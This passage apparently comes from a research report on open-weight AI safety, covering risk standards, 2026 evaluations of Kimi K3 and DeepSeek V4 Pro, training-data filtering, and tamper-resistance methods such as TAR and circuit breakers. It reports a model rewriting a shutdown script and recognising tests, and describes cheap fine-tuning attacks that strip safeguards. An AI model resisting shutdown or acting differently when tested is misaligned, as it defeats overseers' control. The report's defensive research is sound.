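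On the long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused them all, while the modified version did better than the experts. A tester who saw only these refusals would find it hard to tell whether the model could have answered. Clever prompts can get past some refusals, though usually less thoroughly than fine-tuning, and they cannot show how much a model would improve with further training on specialist data.

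A developer can run such tests itself, but readers then have to trust that it tried hard to show how dangerous its own model could be. SecureBio's work on gpt-oss partly addressed this problem because its staff could question a modified model, but OpenAI had prepared that model. Outsiders can audit the weights without permission only after release, so any audit early enough to change the release decision requires the developer's cooperation.

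### Absolute and marginal risk

Once testers have estimated a model's worst-case capability, the developer needs a standard for judging it. The developer can judge whether the model is dangerous (an absolute standard) or whether it is more dangerous than what people can already get (a marginal standard). OpenAI used both for gpt-oss, applying its High threshold as the absolute standard and a comparison with other open-weight models as the marginal one.

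The case for the marginal standard is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already available to download, and it deprives everyone who would have used the model for good purposes. This argument is strong for any single release but weaker for a series of releases.

Let $b_0$ be the worst-case capability of the best open-weight model available today, $b_n$ the best after $n$ more releases, and $c_n$ the worst-case capability of the $n$th release. Suppose developers treat any increase up to $\varepsilon$ as negligible. The marginal standard then permits a release if

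$$c_n\le b_{n-1}+\varepsilon$$

Each permitted release can raise the baseline by as much as $\varepsilon$, so the only guarantee after $n$ releases is

$$b_n\le b_0+n\varepsilon$$

This limit keeps rising with $n$. If the baseline starts at 40, the danger threshold is 70, and developers ignore increases of up to 3 points per release, ten releases can reach the threshold without breaking the rule. An absolute limit would block the tenth release.

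Developers cannot avoid this by setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, because their measurements are too imprecise. Some of the gpt-oss tests had a margin of error of several percentage points, so a real increase of 3 points could look like no increase, and the same could happen with the next release. Wallace and colleagues warned that, under their own method, a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any single large step, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

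The baseline rose even during the study. At first, the main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which generally did worse than the fine-tuned gpt-oss in SecureBio's tests. Then other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in OpenAI's follow-up comparisons. Under the marginal standard, this strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, though the model was no safer, because withholding it would now have prevented less harm. The least cautious developer can therefore set the baseline for everyone else.

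The absolute standard, by contrast, works best when every developer observes it. Once one developer has released a model above the threshold, another that withholds a similar model gives up that model's benefits and protects people very little. Using both standards makes sense while the best open models are still below the threshold. After one has crossed it, the absolute standard can rule out a release that the other standard would allow, and test results can't determine which standard to follow.

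Marginal comparisons also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out each model's capabilities. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. That error was on the cautious side. But a developer that put more effort into its rivals' models than into its own would make its release look safer than it was.

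Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run a model. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, and needs far more hardware. If a future model matched Kimi K3's scores at the size of gpt-oss-120b, comparing scores would show no added risk, even though many more people could use those abilities.

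### Tests of the 2026 models

Kimi K3 came close to having a government test before its weights were public. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their findings on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. When thezvi reviewed the model that month, Moonshot offered it as a service but had not yet released the weights.

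The institutes tested two hacking skills: exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and working through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results, with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 for comparison.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
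|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on browser flaws | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Press coverage, such as *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), focused on the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. For the marginal standard, GLM-5.2 is the more relevant comparison, because the institutes had switched off the closed models' external safeguards. An ordinary customer cannot do this, so an attacker could not count on getting that performance. Kimi K3 was a clear advance over GLM-5.2 among models that anyone could download.

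The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulation had no active defenders. A year earlier, OpenAI's specially trained gpt-oss had failed to complete an attack on any of its five emulated test networks without help. The tests differ, so this comparison gives only a rough indication of how much open models have improved.

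Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with the hacking tasks, so refusals did not lower its scores. But The Decoder describes no attempt to improve the model through further training, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The scores are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve with the weights.

CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release in April 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models across mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. A lag in general ability helps track competition between countries, but it does not establish whether a model is safe to release.

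The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI examined the model's dangers more directly. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that DeepSeek commissioned the assessment of an August version and agreed not to review or block the findings. The results appeared in November as Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia found the model less dangerous than the strongest open-weight and closed models in all five areas it tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests.

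Concordia also ran the model with and without additional guardrails. The results without them matter most for an open-weight release. Prompt attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. In 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails, and 12 per cent with them, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. Concordia urged caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

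Concordia's test was independent, but it examined only the model's inputs and outputs. Concordia used DeepSeek's online service and did not modify the weights. Its findings on dangerous capabilities therefore do not show what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and they came out about three months after the version it tested.

The Chinese company Tencent instead released Hy4 in November without the weights. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own specialists found no increased hacking risk and no meaningful help with harmful biology. Two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, also worked on tests before the release, according to Stan. Tencent said it would publish the weights later with a report on its safety testing, so there is time for a full-access audit before then. An audit would be especially informative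 for Hy4 because Tencent excluded material on breaking into systems from the model's cybersecurity training, and anyone with the weights could try to train the model on that material.

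## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Tencent used a form of data filtering when it kept material on breaking into systems out of Hy4's cybersecurity training. Developers who filter data remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns what they contain. Putting that knowledge back should take much more work than removing a refusal.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so fine-tuning only has to change how the model responds. A few examples can be enough, because they all teach the same behavior, which carries over to subjects the examples never mention. Adding knowledge that was filtered out takes more data, because text about one virus supplies few facts about another. An attacker has to find the documents the developer removed, or similar ones, and train the model on enough of them for it to learn the facts.

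Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge, tends to fail for the same reason as refusal training. Fine-tuning often restores the knowledge quickly, which suggests that most of it was still in the weights.

### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is the most thorough public test of filtering. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They aimed to filter out "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about virology and laboratory methods that relate to biological weapons but are harmless enough to use in public research.

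They started from a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on such subjects, assembled by the makers of WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. The filter searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This search takes very little compute, and it kept about 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

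A classifier can then check the documents that the word search has flagged. The team trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to do this. It scores each document in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold. They set the threshold low because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

They built two main versions of the filter. The strong version removes every document the word search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a final phase that used better text and more science. The weak version does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0 per cent. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

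Using both stages on all the data would add 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. About two thirds of that goes to extracting the keywords and producing labelled examples, which a developer would do once for each subject. Running the classifier over the flagged documents adds about a quarter of one per cent, so the extra computation should not deter a developer from filtering.

The filter's accuracy is harder to judge. On one set of test documents, the word search caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones. This figure is probably too high, because the relevant papers in the test set came from the same collection as the keywords. The web pages in the set were ones that the word search had already flagged, so the test could not reveal relevant pages that it had missed. More than half of the documents the word search flagged were harmless.

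### What the filtered models did not know

WMDP's biology section has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and many of them are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version, which never shows the model the four choices together and checks which one it assigns the highest probability.

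| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, without guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer choices were hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice questions they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, either because some knowledge had got past the filter or because the questions still contained clues. To check whether the filtered models were less used to multiple-choice tests, the team gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on harmless questions. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

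Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability. Scores on one of the four general tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, varied by 7 points between the models. Removing virology could hardly have caused that, so small differences in the average probably mean little. But the evaluation of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the knowledge being removed, so it could have missed losses that someone working on vaccines might well notice.

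The unfiltered model was also weak. It answered 43 per cent of the harder multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a weak model. With a stronger model, there would be more knowledge for filtering to keep out, but the model might also be better at inferring what is missing.

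For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the choices were hidden. Tests of the released models alone would have given little reason to prefer either method.

### Training the knowledge back in

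O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subjects that filtering had removed. By their estimate, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than the models with circuit breaking. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged, so filtering also protects against accidental damage by well-meaning users.

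The attack was demanding because its training text included papers that WMDP's questions were drawn from. But it was also lenient, because O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model and report the average, whereas an attacker would keep the most successful result. TamperBench's search ran up to 40 trials per attack. The claim that these models withstand 10,000 steps would therefore be stronger if a wide search had failed to break them.

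The budget sounds large, but it is easy to convert into computing. Training takes about six operations per weight per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. With $N$ weights and $D$ tokens, the attack requires

$$C\approx 6ND=6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx1.3\times10^{19}$$

operations. Pretraining the same model used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many.

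Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for gpt-oss, that comes to 68 dollars. An attacker who tried 40 different settings would pay about 2,700 dollars. Attacking a model with 70 billion weights using the same number of tokens would cost roughly ten times as much, still under 1,000 dollars per run. No plausible rental price would make the cost of computing a serious obstacle.

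The designers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data, and note that WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. That figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, because it includes the cost of writing expert questions and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. But dangerous material should be harder to find than these harmless stand-ins, and choosing it well takes expertise.

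How much harder is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort spent assembling such data and the data's effect on a model is poorly understood. Researchers could measure it on a harmless subject by giving people with different levels of training a fixed time to assemble a dataset, then testing how much knowledge each dataset restored. If expertise turned out to be the main barrier, filtering would mostly stop novices, who would gain the most from a model's help, and it would stop them only until an expert published a retrained copy.

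### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has tried filtering out a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, this cut accuracy above chance by about a third. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

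The equivalent reduction on the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* was 40 to 50 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the subjects, models and questions differed. Chen and colleagues also left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising dangerous documents. The most accurate in advance testing was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the advance test was misleading because its documents were written by a language model and differed from real web pages. To find out whether a filter works, a developer therefore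 has to train a model on the filtered data, and may not learn that the filter failed until the end.

Filtering apparently worked less well for OpenAI. The company removed harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team at OpenAI found the filtering ineffective.

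This may be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker in OpenAI's study had specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, which made it a much harder test than 68 dollars' worth of fine-tuning. The filters may also have differed in how much they removed, and OpenAI's base model was far more capable. Casper and colleagues suspect that implementation details matter a great deal, but could not compare the two cases properly because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do it.

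### Filtering passages instead of documents

A filter that can only keep or discard whole documents must either remove a harmless article that contains one dangerous paragraph or leave that paragraph in the training data. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from a training set of English documents because a few of them quoted French sentences.

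Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove only the relevant words and phrases. Their classifier labels each token in context, so it can tell a computer virus from a biological one. They either left the flagged tokens in place but did not train the model to predict them, or blanked them out. Their models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content instead and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

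They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured the results by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model with whole documents removed did as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing, and the model with blanked-out tokens did as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. The blanked-out-token model scored close to chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, but it also became slightly worse at biology.

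Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when tokens on that subject were blanked out of its training data. After refusal training on medical questions, their model with blanked-out tokens refused such questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed did poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

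Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to restore a model's knowledge to the unfiltered level. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison after removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Both studies used the unlearning method RMU as the baseline, so their results can be compared.

| Study | What the designers removed | Text needed to restore the knowledge, relative to unlearning |
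|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Training on medical tokens, which stayed visible | 3 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens, blanked out | 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles | 6.5 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 7 times |

Filtering beat unlearning every time, and both studies compared whole-document filtering with a method the researchers were proposing, so they had no reason to exaggerate filtering's benefits. But the size of the advantage varies widely: a factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the tenfold advantage over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies also measured how well a model predicts text rather than how well it answers questions, and their models had at most 1.8 billion weights. Document filtering clearly helps, but a developer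 can't assume a tenfold advantage.

The advantage of filtering individual tokens depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted a small share of the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model less capable in general.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

The main weakness of any filter is the documents it misses, because the model learns from them as it would from ordinary text. Developers can instead let the model learn the dangerous subject but steer that knowledge into a part of the network that they can delete before release.

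Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the network's weights for biology. Training on text labelled as biology changed only those weights. The team switched them off when the model trained on text labelled as something else, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

The method is attractive because deleting the reserved weights also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled biology text. Those weights already specialise in biology, so such text tends to change them more than the others. In a model with 254 million weights, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general training by 6 per cent. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after the stricter of the two filters.

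*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for every restricted subject. One training run can then produce many versions of a model, depending on which modules the developer keeps. The paper tests GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code.

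With accurate labels, GRAM and filtering gave nearly the same results in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half the labels were missing, GRAM did much better. Its models predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training, while the filtered models matched one that had completed 85 per cent. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, so the models learned from it.

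The evidence on tampering is thin. Roland and colleagues allowed the attacker about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that an attacker with more tokens would recover part of the knowledge. They trained each model with 2 billion or more weights only once. Anthropic, two of whose researchers worked on GRAM, says it has not tested the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model.

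Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this problem for mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method gathers hazardous knowledge in certain experts and keeps them in place during fine-tuning. According to the paper, the router continues to send related text to these experts, so new hazardous knowledge collects there too. The developer then removes these experts from the public model and can keep the full version for authorised users.

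For an open release, removing modules has one clear advantage over filtering, which is that the developer does not have to choose between a model that knows virology and one that does not, or pay to train both. But people can still retrain the released model, and the available results suggest that it resists retraining only about as well as a filtered one.

### Why the subject matters

Filtering has worked best when researchers removed a whole scientific field from the training data. Filtering out toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests has worked much less well, and has sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts.

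O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Knowledge of a field consists of many precise facts, each found in relatively few documents. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being rude or agreeing to help with a crime, and requires no rare information. A model trained on text without insults still learns the words and grammar needed to form them, and a few examples can teach it how to combine them.

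They tested this idea on models with 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that taught them to comply with harmful requests, and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, which had performed much worse than filtering on biological knowledge, worked well here. The models were small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones, but it fits the explanation.

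Refusal is also a propensity, so no amount of filtering will make a model refuse reliably. At best, a filtered model will agree to help but have no useful information to give.

Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering out narrow scientific topics did not give lasting protection, even though such topics are clearly knowledge. One likely reason is that a model can infer what was removed from related material, just as someone who knows organic chemistry well can often work out how a particular compound behaves. An attacker also needs less data to teach the model a narrow topic. If this explanation is right, a developer can make a filter more durable by widening it, but a wider filter also removes more knowledge that honest users want. A general-purpose model can probably do without some areas of virology, but not without chemistry.

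### Teaching false information

A model's false beliefs might be harder to undo than its ignorance, because an attacker would have to correct them before teaching it the truth. Researchers at Anthropic had already shown that training a model on invented documents could change its beliefs, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to use this as a defence.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on biothreat subjects in two ways. One version replaced advanced details with errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other was much cruder and filled the papers with misplaced school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the final phase of pretraining for models whose training data had already been through the strong filter.

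Adding the false documents did not work. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed to relearn the subject slightly more slowly under fine-tuning. On the other tests, the documents brought no improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. They also think that Claude's piecemeal changes did not give the models a consistent false account to learn.

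A more careful set of documents, in which the same errors recur and support one another, might work better. Testing it would require questions that a model cannot answer correctly by guessing. If the documents worked, the model could confidently give false information about a pathogen to a doctor or student who had no idea that the developer had planted it, whereas a model trained without that information may give a vague or visibly confused answer.

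### What a test at frontier scale would need

The largest filtered model in these studies has 6.9 billion weights, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject, and Roland and colleagues found the same. But Rathi and Radford also found that, as models grew, attackers needed less text to restore the knowledge, relative to the computing spent on pretraining. Retraining a filtered frontier model may therefore cost more than retraining a small one, but still very little compared with its original training.

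They also warn that the encouraging trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that escape the filter. O'Brien is more pessimistic, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold up as models improve. He worries about companies treating it as a robust solution. Attackers can still retrain a filtered model or give it the missing documents to read.

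The number of missed passages grows with the training set. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, that one token in a thousand comes from a document on the dangerous subject, and that the filter catches 98 per cent of them. The filter would miss 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. These tokens would be spread thinly through the rest of the training data, but nobody knows how much that dilution helps.

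Expecting a filter to catch 98 per cent would also be optimistic outside English. *Deep Ignorance* took its web text, and the labels for testing its filter on web pages, from an English-language collection. Frontier models train on dozens of languages and can often answer in one language using what they have read in another, so a filter that works well in English but poorly in Russian might protect very little. A useful test would measure how well the filter works in each major language, on documents that people had found without using the filter, and would then question the trained model in all those languages.

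Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can sometimes infer things that no single document states. Casper and colleagues review research in which language models drew general conclusions from information scattered across their training data, and they ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way from data that a filter has correctly approved. No theory predicts when this would happen. It would also be hard to recognise, since a model's score on a removed subject could also rise because the filter missed some documents. To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent a subject, so that they know exactly which documents mention it, and train models only on the background facts from which a capable reader could work it out. If larger models began to answer questions about the invented subject, inference would be the only explanation.

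The most direct test is to train two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and attack both. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on models with 6.9 billion weights, under a $476,000 computing contract that covered all their pretraining runs. One training run of gpt-oss-120b cost several times as much, and few developers would pay for a second frontier model they never planned to release. Training pairs of smaller models at several sizes would cost less and at least show whether the benefit of filtering grows or shrinks with model size.

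Outsiders who attack a released model cannot tell what the filter contributed unless they know what it removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering, but none gives precise details of the method, the amount removed or the results. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who came up with the idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

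Some secrecy is also legitimate, because a list of the removed documents would give an attacker a ready-made dataset. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the removed text for this reason. A developer could similarly withhold the text but publish the subjects covered, the share of documents removed, the error rates in each language, and the scores of two smaller models, one trained with the filter and one without. This wouldn't help an attacker much, and it would let other researchers work out why filtering failed in gpt-oss when it had worked elsewhere.

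## Training methods that make weights harder to modify

To filter a finished model's training data, a developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Several other methods instead add a short phase of training to the finished model. The goal is to make harmful abilities hard to restore by fine-tuning while keeping the model as useful as it was.

These methods all work on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a given text. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful text lowers its loss on that text, and the defender tries to make this fine-tuning slow or make it ruin the model.

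### Unlearning and circuit breakers

In the simplest kind of unlearning, the developer trains the model to raise its loss on text about a dangerous subject, while training it normally on other text so that it doesn't forget everything else.

Other methods change the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that a text produces inside the network. RMU, which Rathi and Radford used as a baseline, pushes the representation of dangerous text towards a fixed random direction, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. Zou, Phan and colleagues built on RMU in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They argued that a random target is unnecessary, because the new representation only has to be useless for the harmful task.

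Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text $x$, and $\tilde r(x)$ the representation in the model under training. For a harmful text $x_h$ and a harmless text $x_b$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{break}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\tilde r(x_h)\cdot r(x_h)}{\|\tilde r(x_h)\|\,\|r(x_h)\|}\right),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{keep}}=\|\tilde r(x_b)-r(x_b)\|$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new representations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the new harmful representation until it is at right angles to the old one, and the second keeps harmless representations from changing. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weight on the second increases during training.

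The method reduces the model's abilities very little. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score on a test of conversation fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and the average on a set of general tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3 per cent. Zou and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack, some using prompts and others manipulating the model's inputs or activations directly. The average share of harmful requests that succeeded, across these attacks and a test without any attack, fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent.

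None of those attacks retrained the model, and circuit breaking did much worse against attacks that did. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the same model in five ways, harmful requests succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without circuit breakers. Circuit breaking was also among the defences that brought no improvement in TamperBench, where Hossain and colleagues attacked the weights published by circuit breaking's designers. It works well against harmful prompts, by its designers' figures, but an open-weight developer can't rely on it to survive fine-tuning.

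### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) includes fine-tuning attacks in the defender's training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method as two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and the outer loop trains the model to resist it.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as a form of unlearning that maps dangerous text to random representations. Each round of the outer loop then has four steps:

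1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the change in its weights that would have made it safer.
3. Compute a second change that keeps the defended model good at ordinary text.
4. Apply both changes to the defended model, discard the attacked copy and start again.

Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

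$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta);D_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}})$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $a$ is an attack drawn from it at random, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack. $\mathbb E$ is the average over such draws. $D_{\text{TR}}$ is text on the dangerous subject and $D_{\text{retain}}$ is ordinary text. The tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss $\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the defended model predicts ordinary text well and its internal representations of that text have changed little. The coefficients $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each loss counts.

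An exact solution would have to trace how every step of an attack depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR approximates this by computing the change at the attacked weights and applying it to the defended ones, as though the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight. It also saves computation by reusing the intermediate models from each simulated attack. A 64-step attack passes through 64 of them, and each can serve as the result of a shorter attack.

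The choice of $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, which eventually kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack. Training the model to maximize the attacker's loss, the obvious choice, made that loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but then it fell. For refusals they used another loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

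The comparison of TAR with older unlearning methods used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology, most of them 500 steps long. The score on WMDP's biology questions measures dangerous knowledge, and the score on unrelated subjects in MMLU measures general knowledge. Both tests are multiple-choice, and guessing gives 25 per cent on each.

| Model | General knowledge | Dangerous knowledge before attack | After attack (average) |
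|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| LLMU (unlearning) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The unlearned models look almost as safe as TAR until someone attacks them. TAR's advantage after attack is large, but it is an average, with the weaknesses that Qi and colleagues found in such averages. TAR's loss of general knowledge is also large, at 12.6 points in the biology version and an average of 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. A version with a smaller $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ lost only 4.8 points, and its dangerous knowledge rose to 39.9 per cent after attack, so it may be possible to keep much of the benefit with less than half the loss of general knowledge.

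TAR worked less well for refusals, and few developers would accept the trade-off. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model, while TAR lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

A TAR model can still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its dangerous-knowledge score by only 2. But when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model usually does badly on general knowledge as well. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that it could also affect an honest user whose data contain some of the restricted material. That user would end up with a poor model and might not know why.

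### SEAM: making harmful retraining damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a training method designed to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. In TAR, this damage is only a side effect. An attacker facing SEAM would have to choose between a weak attack that fails and a strong one that leaves the model unusable.

Let $g_a(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, averaged over a set of them, and $g_b(\theta)$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM's central term is the cosine of the angle between them:

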